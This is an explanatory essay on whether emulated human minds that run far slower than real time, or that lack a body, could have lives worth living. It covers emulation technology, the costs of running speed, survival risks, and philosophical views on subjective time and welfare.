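# Whether emulated minds that run slowly or lack a body can have lives worth living

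## Emulated minds and the idea of a life worth living

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying the brain of a particular person or animal into software closely enough that the software produces the same mental processes. The resulting mind is called an emulation. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Suppose a team could run an emulation, but only at a thousandth of the speed of a living brain, or only without a physical or virtual body. May they start a mind that will run far too slowly to talk with us, or one that will never see or touch anything?

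The answer depends partly on whether such a life could be good for the one who lives it, and partly on what people owe to those they create. Proposed policies range from an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness, which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants (Chomanski, *Sims and Vulnerability*, 2022), to narrower protections, such as a disputed right to run at human speed.

### How an emulation would work

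*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, divides emulating a brain into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning, as most researchers now picture it, destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. In translation, programs turn the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses between neurons, classifying the cells and estimating properties such as the strength of each connection. In simulation, a computer repeatedly calculates the state of every simulated neuron from its state a moment earlier and the signals reaching it. The team needs to know what the brain's parts are and how they affect one another, but not how the brain produces thought.

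*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a task before the scan, recording the activity of living brains. A wiring diagram alone does not show how the cells behave.

An emulation matches the original's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

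Sandberg and Bostrom also define emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at step t and I the input from outside. The brain follows a rule f, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if its rule F is the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so this strict version is too demanding, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting errors smaller than the brain's own noise. The definition doesn't fix how much real time a step takes, so a computer could spend a millisecond or a day on each one and still satisfy it.

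So far the work has reached insects. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulated fly brain of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, but it had not released the connecting component when The Decoder reported the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Human brains are much further off. As of September 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses was about a cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a researcher who spent a year studying the field, estimates that the first human emulation is decades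 away.

### Running speed and bodies

Subjective time is the time an emulation lives through, counted by its simulated brain processes, while clock time is what ordinary clocks outside the emulation measure. Running speed, written k, is subjective time divided by clock time, so k = 1 is human speed. At k = 1/1000, a subjective day takes nearly three years of clock time. If you asked such an emulation a question and it needed five subjective seconds to reply, you would wait about 83 minutes.

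Early and very detailed models could realistically run slowly. Researchers have run a model of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations per second. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the Allen Institute's *one of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*. GeekWire reported that the machine needed up to 32 seconds to compute one second of activity, which gives a k of about 1/32. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the model is not a copy of any particular mouse. A faster machine or a simpler model would change the figure, but a team with a working human model might well have to choose between running it slowly and not running it.

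An emulation could control a robot, or it could have a simulated body, which is software that sends the emulated brain the signals that eyes, skin and ears would have sent, and that moves on the brain's command in a simulated environment. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists simulating a body and environment as one of four essential technologies, along with scanning, translating and running. The team could also supply neither a robot nor a simulation, which would leave a bodiless mind, with no body of any kind and no sensory input. An emulation with a good simulated body has no flesh either, but it might feel sun on its arms, whereas a bodiless mind would have only its thoughts, its memories and whatever it could imagine.

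Running slowly is also a bigger problem for an emulation with a robot body than for one in a simulated environment. An operator can slow the simulation down along with the brain, so that a dropped cup still falls at the pace the emulation expects, but can't slow down the physical world. If a robot whose brain ran at k = 1/1000 tipped over, it would hit the floor long before the brain registered the fall.

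An emulation may have no say in how it is run. Sandberg warned, in a passage Chomanski quotes, that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter it. The same access would let an operator set its speed or cut off its senses.

### Whether an emulation would have experiences

People who think software could have experiences usually rely on substrate neutrality, the view that a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers popularized an argument for this view in which surgeons replace a conscious person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. She would go on talking and acting as before. If experience depended on biology, hers would have to fade or vanish during the replacement while her thinking continued undisturbed, which is hard to believe.

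Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that emulation can rely on this view. He considers three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. On the higher-order theory, a state is conscious when the mind has a further thought about it. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many mental processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories describe functions that software could in principle perform. The biological theory holds instead that the specific machinery of our neurons is essential, so a program would lack experience however well it copied what the neurons do.

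The philosopher Ned Block supports the biological theory with an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. If the experimenter points to any one row after the letters disappear, people can report three or four letters from it, which suggests that they saw the whole array. Without a pointer, they can report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that people experience more than they can report, and therefore that experience can't just be availability for report. Other researchers dispute this reading, and Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility.

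His other argument does not depend on a particular theory of consciousness. A wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that alter how neurons work. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, such chemicals act on every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can make a person calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring. A copy of the wiring alone might therefore lack moods and drives. This omission would be especially serious for welfare, because the copy would lack valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad.

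But the chemical argument counts more against crude emulations than against emulation in general. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that tracks neurotransmitter concentrations. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as even a minimal emulation only if it includes interacting systems of these chemicals. Mandelbaum worries that requiring finer detail might make the task hopeless, especially if it meant modeling individual molecules. His worry is about whether anyone will build an emulation, not about what it would be like to be one. He also spends little time on the objection that minds need bodies, since a team able to copy a whole brain could presumably add simulated senses. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the case of a mind that is given no senses.

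The economist Robin Hanson, who calls emulations "ems", judged in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that two of the paper's three main claims were true but long known, and that the third was false.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and forecasters, how likely it is that some brain simulations could in principle have subjective experiences. The median answer was 88% and the mean 81.3%. For machine learning systems, such as today's language models, the median was 70%. But participants gave a median probability of 15% that the first conscious computer system would be a brain simulation.

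A cautious reader might not put much weight on the exact numbers, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. Nor can a survey settle a metaphysical question. But the answers do suggest that substrate neutrality, or something near it, is a common working assumption among people who study the subject. Everything that follows likewise assumes that a sufficiently detailed emulation has experiences, including pleasant and unpleasant ones. If the biological theory is right, a slow or bodiless emulation has no experiences and therefore no welfare.

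### What makes a life worth living

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare, or what makes a life go well for whoever lives it, into three families. Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain, broadly understood to include contentment and boredom as well as bodily sensations. On this view, a bodiless mind that happily did mathematics all day would be doing well.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Copying an adult's mind also copies her desires, perhaps to hold her children or go back to her garden, and a slow or bodiless existence could frustrate most of them even if the emulation felt no pain. The emulation's desires might change in time, but desire theorists disagree about how much new, more modest desires should count.

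The third family, objective list theories, holds that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement. One consideration raised by Caviola and Saad's participants was that human-level welfare is a high bar for an AI system if the list includes love and friendship. An emulated human would presumably have the capacity for friendship, but a slow one might have no one to be friends with.

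In the simplest sense, a life is worth living if its lifetime welfare is above the neutral level, where a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Hedonists can place this level roughly where pleasures and pains balance, given their strength and duration. Other theories of welfare have no such obvious zero point, so it is much harder to say how much frustration or loneliness would make a life worse than neutral. Since the measure covers a whole lifetime, an emulation could spend a dreadful week without senses while engineers repaired its simulated body and still have a good life overall. A life can also be much poorer than an ordinary human one and still be above neutral, so what a slow or bodiless emulation would miss does not by itself prove that its life would be bad.

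"Worth living" is ambiguous in another way, as the philosopher David Benatar pointed out in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). It can mean worth continuing or worth starting. Benatar observed that most people think the life of someone who lacks a limb is well worth continuing, but many of them also think it better not to create a person who will lack one. It takes stronger reasons to end a life than to refrain from starting one, because someone who already exists has plans, attachments and an interest in carrying on, which a merely possible person lacks. Benatar concluded that no life is worth starting, but one can accept the distinction without accepting that conclusion. Chomanski, for example, sets aside the general case against procreation to ask about artificial minds in particular.

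The distinction is hard to apply to emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom leave open whether an emulation would be the same person as the one whose brain was copied. If it is, switching it on continues an existing life, and the less demanding standard may be enough. If it is a new person with someone else's memories, switching it on starts a life, but unlike a newborn, this person has an adult's plans and attachments from the first moment.

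### Four cases

The following cases are invented to separate the effects of speed from those of lacking a body. In each case, a team emulates the same healthy woman of fifty, who agreed to it before she died. The emulated woman has all her memories and no physical pain.

| Case | Running speed | Body and senses | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Slow with companions | k = 1/1000 | Simulated body | Other emulations at the same speed |
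| 2. Slow and alone | k = 1/1000 | Simulated body | Only people at human speed |
| 3. Bodiless at human speed | k = 1 | None | None that she can perceive |
| 4. Slow and bodiless | k = 1/1000 | None | None that she can perceive |

The two women with simulated bodies differ only in whether they have companions. If the one with companions could live well and the one without could not, the problem would be living at a different speed from everyone else, rather than slowness itself. That difference is large for the lone woman, who experiences only eleven days while her daughter lives through thirty years.

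The bodiless woman at human speed has no such mismatch, but she has lost everything that reached her through her senses, so her case tests whether thought, memory and imagination alone can make a life worth living. The slow and bodiless woman is not obviously worse off. She perceives no outside world to fall behind, so she may have no way of noticing that she runs slowly. Slowness might then only reduce the number of subjective hours she gets before somebody switches off the machine.

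## What running slowly costs and changes

A team might run an emulation slowly because its machine can't go any faster, or because running it faster would cost more. Her speed affects how much life she is likely to get before something destroys the machine, and how well she can deal with anyone outside it.

### What speed costs

Computing and memory would probably be the main expenses. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015), a post for the research project AI Impacts, uses an argument from Hanson to show how speed affects each. In its example, an emulation called Anna runs twice as fast as one called Ben, so she needs about twice as much computing power. But she needs about the same amount of memory, because the machine has to store everything in her brain at any speed.

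Let c be the cost of computing one subjective hour, and m the cost of memory for one clock hour. In each clock hour an emulation at speed k lives through k subjective hours, so:

cost per clock hour = c·k + m

Dividing by k gives the price of each hour she lives through:

cost per subjective hour = c + m/k

The table uses invented prices of $10 for c and one cent for m.

| Running speed | Cost per clock hour | Cost per subjective hour |
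| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10.01 | $10.01 |
| 1/10 | $1.01 | $10.10 |
| 1/100 | $0.11 | $11.00 |
| 1/1000 | $0.02 | $20.00 |
| 1/10,000 | $0.011 | $110.00 |

Running an emulation slowly costs less per clock hour but more per subjective hour. Someone with a fixed sum who didn't mind when the emulation lived would buy her the most subjective time by running her fast. Running slowly suits people with a small but steady income, or people who want her to be around at some distant date, perhaps because they expect computers to be cheaper by then.

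The savings tail off near k = m/c, which is 1/1000 at these prices, because computing and memory cost the same there. Halving the speed from k = 1 nearly halves the hourly bill, but halving it from 1/1000 saves only a quarter, and no slowdown from there can save more than half. Hanson therefore expects the slowest emulations to run at around this speed.

From the prices of the time, he estimated that an emulation would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle speed, it would experience about three seconds in a thousand years, and an emulation that had been running since the Big Bang would have experienced about 1.4 years.

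This estimate assumes that computing and memory will keep getting cheaper at similar rates, as Grace says they had in the past. Supercomputers give some reason to doubt this. In Zanichelli and colleagues' comparison, El Capitan, a current American machine, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator as it stood in 2004, but only about 540 times the memory. These figures measure capacity rather than price, and they cover only fast memory, whereas a very slow emulation could keep most of her brain on cheap disks. Still, if processing gets cheaper faster than storage, m/c will rise and running extremely slowly will save less money.

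### Retiring at low speed

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) forecasts an economy in which emulations do most of the work. He thinks the cost of running one would be roughly proportional to its speed, across at least the range from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Workers would typically run about a thousand times faster than we do. After a few subjective centuries, their minds would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones and they would have to retire, which they could do very cheaply by running slowly.

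In his Slate Star Codex review of the book, Scott Alexander gives the example of a retiree who has saved $10 when a year at human speed costs $100. If she invests the $10 at 1%, she earns ten cents a year, which is enough to run her indefinitely at a thousandth of human speed (k = 1/1000).

The example leaves out the cost of memory. If her income y and the costs m and c are all measured per clock year, the fastest speed she can afford is (y − m)/c. If her memory cost five cents a year, she would have to slow down to 1/2000. If it cost ten cents, her interest would pay to store her but not to run her.

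Hanson also expects speed to divide emulations into classes. Speeds would cluster, with each cluster about eight times faster than the next slower one, and faster emulations would have higher status. Cities might have separate districts for different speeds. He compares retirees to ghosts, partly because other emulations would not see them without asking to.

He thinks that giving each emulation one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible. With equal votes, a rich person could run 500 voters at k = 1/1000 for the price of one at human speed, based on the prices in the table. But weighting by speed would give each of those slow emulations only a thousandth of a vote.

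Much of this forecast depends on competitive markets with little regulation. Hanson also assumed that emulations would arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, which now looks doubtful. If other AI systems did most of the work, employers would have less reason to run emulations at high speed, and the class system might be quite different. But the cost formula would still hold, and living slowly on a small income would still be attractive.

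### How fast brain simulations run today

Simulations of large brains generally run slowly today because researchers have no faster machine. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two human-scale simulations, one of the cerebellum and another, the Digital Twin Brain, of the whole brain. Their reported speeds appear below, alongside that of a mouse cortex simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to compute one second of activity |
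| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-scale cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 seconds |
| Digital Twin Brain (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Up to 32 seconds |

The Digital Twin Brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the mouse model, yet it runs only about two to four times more slowly. This is partly because it represents each neuron as a single point, while the mouse model represents each one as a tree with hundreds of interacting compartments. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the mouse model, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. A k of 1/1000 is therefore realistic for a detailed model.

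The largest of these projects is more recent. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its abstract gives the speed as 24.44 quadrillion operations per second, but we cannot work out from that figure alone how long the machine took to compute a second of brain activity.

None of these is an emulation of a person. The Digital Twin Brain uses MRI scans to set the density of neurons in blocks three millimetres across, and other scans to estimate how likely neurons in one block are to connect with neurons in another. Its developers then adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people doing a visual task, but they didn't trace any individual's synapses. The mouse model can't rewire its own connections, and it lacks detailed sensory input and the chemicals that modulate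 neurons.

CerebroSim saves memory by regenerating synapses as needed with a fixed procedure, instead of storing them all. This would probably not work for emulating a real person. A person's memories presumably depend on connections shaped by their own experience, which no general procedure would reproduce. The emulation would have to store those connections, so it could not avoid the cost m this way.

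How fast an emulation would run depends on how much biological detail it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second, a little slower than El Capitan, could in theory run the least demanding version at a thousand times human speed and the most demanding at a trillionth of human speed.

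Extra processors might not help much either. Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal brains are now memory capacity and how fast chips can exchange data.

### Life at a thousandth of human speed

At k = 1/1000, a clock year lasts about 8.8 subjective hours. If the emulated woman writes to her daughter and the daughter takes a day to reply, the wait feels like about 86 seconds to the woman. If she then spends ten subjective minutes on her own reply, her daughter waits about a week. To live for 80 subjective years, she would need the machine to run for 80,000 clock years.

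If an emulated person's surroundings run as slowly as she does, slowness need not change anything for her inside the simulation. Her brain goes through the same states in the same order as it would at human speed, so she keeps her memories and temperament. By her own watch, she reads a novel as quickly as she used to, and a cup of simulated tea takes as long to cool. This doesn't settle whether an hour lived this slowly is worth as much as an ordinary hour.

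If the operator put live video of the street in her window, though, she would see a whole day and night go by in 86 seconds.

Slowness changes her position relative to people outside. She loses conversation with them, and she can't keep up with the news, because half an hour with a newspaper takes her three weeks of clock time, and by then most of the stories will be out of date.

She is also in a poor position to bargain. Suppose the company running the machine must give her thirty days' notice before it switches her off. She has 43 subjective minutes to read the letter, find a lawyer and object. Elections held every four years are 35 hours apart for her. She can offer an employer about one working day a year, and Hanson points out that slower workers risk seeing their jobs change before their careers end. She would probably depend on savings or somebody's goodwill.

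A trustee at human speed could answer letters and go to court for her. This would help, but she would have to trust a long succession of strangers, because a trustee's forty years of service would last about two weeks for her.

How much these things matter depends on the ratio between her speed and other people's. In Hanson's economy, a worker running at a thousand times human speed would live through eleven and a half days while a retiree at k = 1/1000 spoke for one second of the retiree's own time. Biological humans would also be slow there, at a thousandth of the worker's speed, though their brains had not changed.

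If money is the only reason for running slowly, varying the speed could also reduce some of the isolation. Hanson notes that emulations could change speed by changing hardware, so an average of 1/1000 need not mean a steady 1/1000. The operator could keep the woman in storage for most of the year, then run her at human speed for nearly nine hours on a single day, which she could spend talking to her daughter. The computing would cost about the same, provided that the operator could rent a fast machine for the day.

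Her daughter would still be a year older at every meeting, and the woman would still miss almost everything in between. But thirty long conversations over thirty years are much better than exchanging letters where every reply takes a week. A team whose machine can't run at human speed does not have this option.

### The danger of lasting so long

Alexander doubts that his slow retiree would enjoy much of her retirement. He predicts, half joking, that a war among faster emulations would destroy her data centre within a couple of her subjective minutes. Hanson also says that the instability of the emulations' civilization would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live. He suggests, very roughly, that the emulations' whole era might last only a year or two. A retiree running at k = 1/1000 would experience two years as about 17 and a half hours.

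A less dramatic assumption still gives a slow emulation a short life. If there is a constant 1% chance each clock year that something destroys the emulation, its expected survival time is 1/0.01, or 100 clock years. An emulation running at human speed would experience this as a long human life. At k = 1/1000, it would experience only a tenth of a subjective year, or about 36 days.

Her chance of reaching her first subjective birthday, after a thousand clock years, is about 1 in 23,000. If an emulation runs at k times human speed and its risk of death each clock year is h, its expected subjective lifetime is k/h years. To expect 80 subjective years at her speed, she would need a yearly risk of about 0.00125%.

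The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the calculation applies only to dangers that depend on clock time, such as wars, fires, bankruptcies and changes of government. Running slowly makes these risks a thousand times greater for each subjective year she lives through. It doesn't change the yearly risk from dangers that depend on subjective time, such as the growing inflexibility that Hanson expects after a few centuries of experience, or a decision to end one's own life.

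Backups would help against some of these risks. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, or every three and a half days at this speed. If her operator kept copies at three sites, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of destruction, and replaced any lost site by the end of the year, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be one in a million. Her expected lifetime would then be a million clock years, or a thousand subjective ones.

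Relying on that figure would be unwise. Fires at the three sites would be largely independent, but a bankrupt operator would stop paying for all three, and a government that banned emulations might seize every copy. A long war could do as much damage. Few human institutions have lasted even a thousand years, which is only one subjective year for her. So the main threat to a slow emulation may be that people eventually lose the money or the will to keep the machine running.

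A short life is not necessarily bad. According to hedonism, thirty-six pleasant days are well above the neutral level, and a sudden end that the emulated person never noticed would not make them less pleasant. On a desire theory the loss is more serious, because the machine's destruction would frustrate any of her plans that need decades.

### Living among other slow minds

One answer to these problems is for slow emulations to live together. If they all ran at k = 1/1000 in a shared simulation, they could talk, argue, marry and play music without delay. They could also write books for one another and follow their own news. The woman with companions is spared the worst of what the lone woman suffers. It would be hard to argue that she lacks friendship or achievement just because the outside world runs faster.

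Slow emulations could meet comfortably over longer distances than fast ones. Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals take time to travel. This distance is inversely proportional to speed, so at k = 1/1000 it would be 15 million kilometres. Members of a slow community could therefore have their hardware on different continents without noticing a delay. Spreading out would also protect them against local disasters.

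But companions can't replace everyone. The emulated woman remembers her daughter, who will grow old in what feels to her mother like a couple of weeks, and new friends are little comfort for that. An emulation who had never known anyone outside would not have this loss, nor would one whose whole family had joined her at the same speed.

The community would also still depend on the people who own the machine, supply the electricity and make the laws. It can discuss a threat as a group, but only as slowly as its members think. If the operator announces that it will close in a year, a million slow emulations have the same 8.8 subjective hours to respond as one would. The risk of destruction per clock year may be lower for a large community, which might have more money and more friends outside, but it is unlikely to be a thousand times lower.

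A slow-running community could keep one member running at human speed to watch for trouble and negotiate. For a community of a thousand, at the prices used earlier, this would raise the bill from $20 to about $30 a clock hour. The greater burden would fall on whoever kept watch, since she would live through a full year on duty while her friends lived through less than nine hours.

If all thousand members took equal turns, each would spend about half her subjective life on watch, away from the others. In a community of 10,000, the share would fall to about a tenth. Members could instead pay biological people to keep watch, but they would then depend on outsiders again.

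## Experience and welfare in a slowed mind

A slow community can be good for its members only if they feel something. The comparisons so far depend on two disputable assumptions, that the members do feel something and that an hour of subjective time is worth as much to a slow emulation as to us, however long the machine takes to compute it.

### Whether speed matters to having a mind

In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argues that speed matters. He imagines two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower than the other and perhaps made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. Dennett thought we might therefore call the fast machine a mind, but not the slow one.

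Dennett was replying to John Searle, who had argued that running a program could never be enough for having a mind. Dennett thought the right program could be enough if it ran fast enough to deal with its surroundings. He also thought digital computers might never run it that fast. If neurons rely on fast molecular machinery inside them, a computer that had to model all those molecules might not keep up with a living brain.

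But Dennett cared about relative speed. If the important events in our environment happened a hundred times more slowly, he wrote, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. So his argument counts against a robot that hits the floor before its brain registers the fall, but not against the emulated woman whose simulated cup falls at the pace she expects. Even if her only company is people at human speed, and she can't keep up with them on the telephone, she has a mind by Dennett's test because her kitchen and garden keep pace with her.

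Dennett was also writing about intelligence, and a creature too slow to look after itself could still be in pain. In *Mind and Baud Rate*, Suber (1989) distinguishes the rate at which a creature has to process information to survive from the rate, if any, that its brain needs to be conscious at all. He imagines turning down the speed of a brain's signals with a knob. Experience might stop suddenly at some point, or it might fade gradually. In a note added in 2000, he suggests that a mind might instead stay just as sharp and only become slower, if it can't notice the gaps between its own steps even in principle.

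One of his comparisons makes fading seem more likely than it is. A balloon shrinks when the air inside it cools, because the molecules inside slow down while those outside do not. If a computer simulated a balloon at a thousandth of the usual speed, the simulated balloon would stay inflated, because the simulated molecules would hit the simulated rubber as hard as ever. Slowing an emulation is like slowing the simulated balloon. Cooling a living brain is more like cooling the real one, since it would slow some reactions more than others.

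### Timing in brains and in computation

In 1995 the cognitive scientists Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued that thinking happens in real time, and that an adequate account of it must describe how mental processes unfold in time as well as which processes occur. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), quotes them as calling it futile to add timing to a kind of model that has none. They preferred to apply the mathematics of dynamical systems to cognition, an approach Port describes in *The Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (2002). Its equations give how fast each quantity is changing at each moment, and they already describe single neurons very well.

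Van Gelder and Port were criticizing a way of modeling the mind and did not discuss slow brains. Someone might still extend their point to argue that if timing is part of what thinking is, perhaps a slowed brain would be doing something other than thinking.

The mathematics of dynamical systems suggests otherwise. Let x(t) be the state of a brain and I(t) the input from its body and surroundings, and suppose the brain obeys

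dx/dt = F(x, I(t))

Now slow every process in the brain by the factor k, and let the input arrive at the slower pace too. The new state, y, obeys

dy/dt = k·F(y, I(kt))

and the solution is y(t) = x(kt). The slowed brain passes through the same states in the same order, and every interval is longer by the factor 1/k. If two signals used to reach a neuron 20 and 40 milliseconds after a third one, at k = 1/1000 they arrive after 20 and 40 seconds. One delay is still twice the other.

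The derivation works only if the input slows down too. If the outside world kept its old pace, the input would be I(t) instead of I(kt), and the brain would follow a different path, which is why the robot has trouble. But a brain, body and environment that slow down together keep all their relative timings. Someone who thinks absolute timing also matters to experience would have to explain what role it plays, since nothing inside the slowed system could detect the difference.

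The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses timing to argue against conscious computers in general. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes him as writing that in computation "only sequence matters". A microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps, and the algorithm would be the same. But he thinks time is continuous and inescapable for living brains. This point fits his broader case for tying consciousness to living organisms in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025).

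If Seth is right, running an emulation at human speed would not give it experience. The computer would still work in separate steps, and engineers would only have adjusted the gaps between them so that the emulation answered on time. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that a slow emulation is worse off than a fast one. Someone could also accept that experience needs a physical process in time but think that a slow process is enough, since a computer running an algorithm has timing even though the algorithm on paper does not.

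*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis, argues that experience would slow down with the brain. Suppose a warlock slows every process in your body while a friend is talking to you. If your experience kept its old pace, you would experience hearing her last sentence before your brain had taken it in. The thesis compares this mismatch to jet lag and treats it as absurd. The argument relies on a fairly modest assumption, that our experience of a conversation tracks what the brain does when it hears and answers.

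If emulations can have experiences at all, slowness alone is a poor reason to deny that a slow one has them. Someone could still hold that experience stops below a certain speed, but Suber asks what would set the cut-off. It might be a new constant of nature, or it might depend on something physical, such as the distance between the brain's parts, but there is little reason to accept either answer.

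### Subjective time as the measure of welfare

Suppose the emulated woman has a toothache for one subjective hour at k = 1/1000, which takes the machine almost 42 days to run. Has she had a toothache for an hour or for six weeks?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which holds that wherever the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They don't argue for the principle. If it is correct, a toothache that feels an hour long to a slowed mind counts as an hour of toothache, however long it lasts by the clock.

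Their examples are about fast minds. If a court sentenced an emulation running a thousand times faster than we do to four calendar years in prison, it would experience 4,000 years there, while a sentence of four subjective years would be over in a day and a half. The problem is reversed for a slow emulation. At k = 1/1000, four calendar years in prison would feel like about 35 hours, and a sentence of four subjective years would last 4,000 calendar years.

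Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether we should relieve a fast AI's pain before a human's, because each second of delay feels longer to the AI. If we should, then an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed should be helped last, since she experiences only 0.6 seconds of pain during a ten-minute delay.

They distinguish subjective time from a person's sense of how quickly time is passing. A stimulant might make someone's thoughts race, so that an afternoon seems longer, but the brain's basic operations probably still run at about the same speed.

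Shulman and Bostrom (2020) rely on the same idea in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. If a digital mind lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they think its gain from the extra life should be measured in subjective years. A rich digital mind could pay to run faster and so fit more life into each calendar year, which a human can hardly do. This is one reason they expect some digital minds to be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. By this measure, a slow emulation is bad value because each of her subjective hours costs more without being worth more.

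### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that subjective duration matters in itself. He argues against the claim that, of two equally intense pains that last equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer is worse. He doesn't assume any particular theory of welfare. He focuses on pain for simplicity but expects his conclusions to hold for other valenced experiences.

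He begins by separating felt duration from judged duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes, but always believes it was five, is no better off for her mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it must be part of how the pain feels. Some evidence suggests that feelings and judgments about time can vary independently. In experiments with sounds lasting up to half a minute, people's sense of how quickly time passed was unrelated to their estimates of how long the sounds lasted, though the two were related over longer periods.

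It is much less clear what the feeling that time has slowed down consists of, and Mogensen thinks we can't tell whether the feeling matters until we know. Comparing different minds is also difficult because time presumably seems to pass neither quickly nor slowly to a hummingbird or to an emulation running at its usual speed. He therefore looks for what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, and considers whether other kinds of minds might always differ from ours in that way.

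**Speed of thought.** A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour reported that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, although it took a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips suggest that events seem slow in such emergencies because people think faster. Mogensen finds this plausible but can't see why thinking faster would make a pain worse. If you burn your hand and your thoughts race, you might pay more attention to the burn or dread what comes next, and this might make the pain more intense. But if the intensity stays the same, he thinks the speed of your thoughts doesn't affect how bad the pain is.

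He is probably right about the burn, but slowing an emulation is a different kind of change. *The Subject in Subjective Time* points out that we tend to imagine faster thinking as a racing mind. If every mental process sped up, the world would instead seem to be in slow motion. When an operator slows the emulated woman, her pain slows down along with her thoughts. Her simulated surroundings slow down too, so her thoughts keep their usual speed relative to everything she perceives. On Arstila and Phillips' account, her toothache should feel as long as it would at human speed.

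Mogensen also raises the problem that there may be no common unit for measuring the amount of thought in very different minds, such as a human's and a fly's. This is less of a problem when we compare the same emulation at two speeds, because we can match the mental processes one by one.

**Frames.** Experience might come in separate frames, like a film, even though it seems continuous. People who watch a spinning disk in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do on screen. Michael Herzog and colleagues found more evidence by showing people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts cancelled out in what people saw if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But with three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were closer together. This suggests that the brain processes visual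 information in blocks of about 450 milliseconds. Some researchers find the evidence for frames unconvincing.

The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that how long an event feels depends on how many frames it takes up. Mogensen asks why a pain should be worse for taking up more of them. Treating a frame as the basic unit of pain may not answer the question, because there could be minds whose experience is continuous. If each unbroken stretch of pain counted as one unit for such minds, eight hours of agony would be no worse for them than one second.

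More frames might let a person feel peaks of pain that fewer frames would average out. This would matter if severe pain is disproportionately bad, as some philosophers think. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. Someone who feels every change suffers an average badness of 34, while someone whose slower frames blur it into a steady 5 suffers 25. But a steady pain has no peaks to miss, so this can't be a general reason for counting frames.

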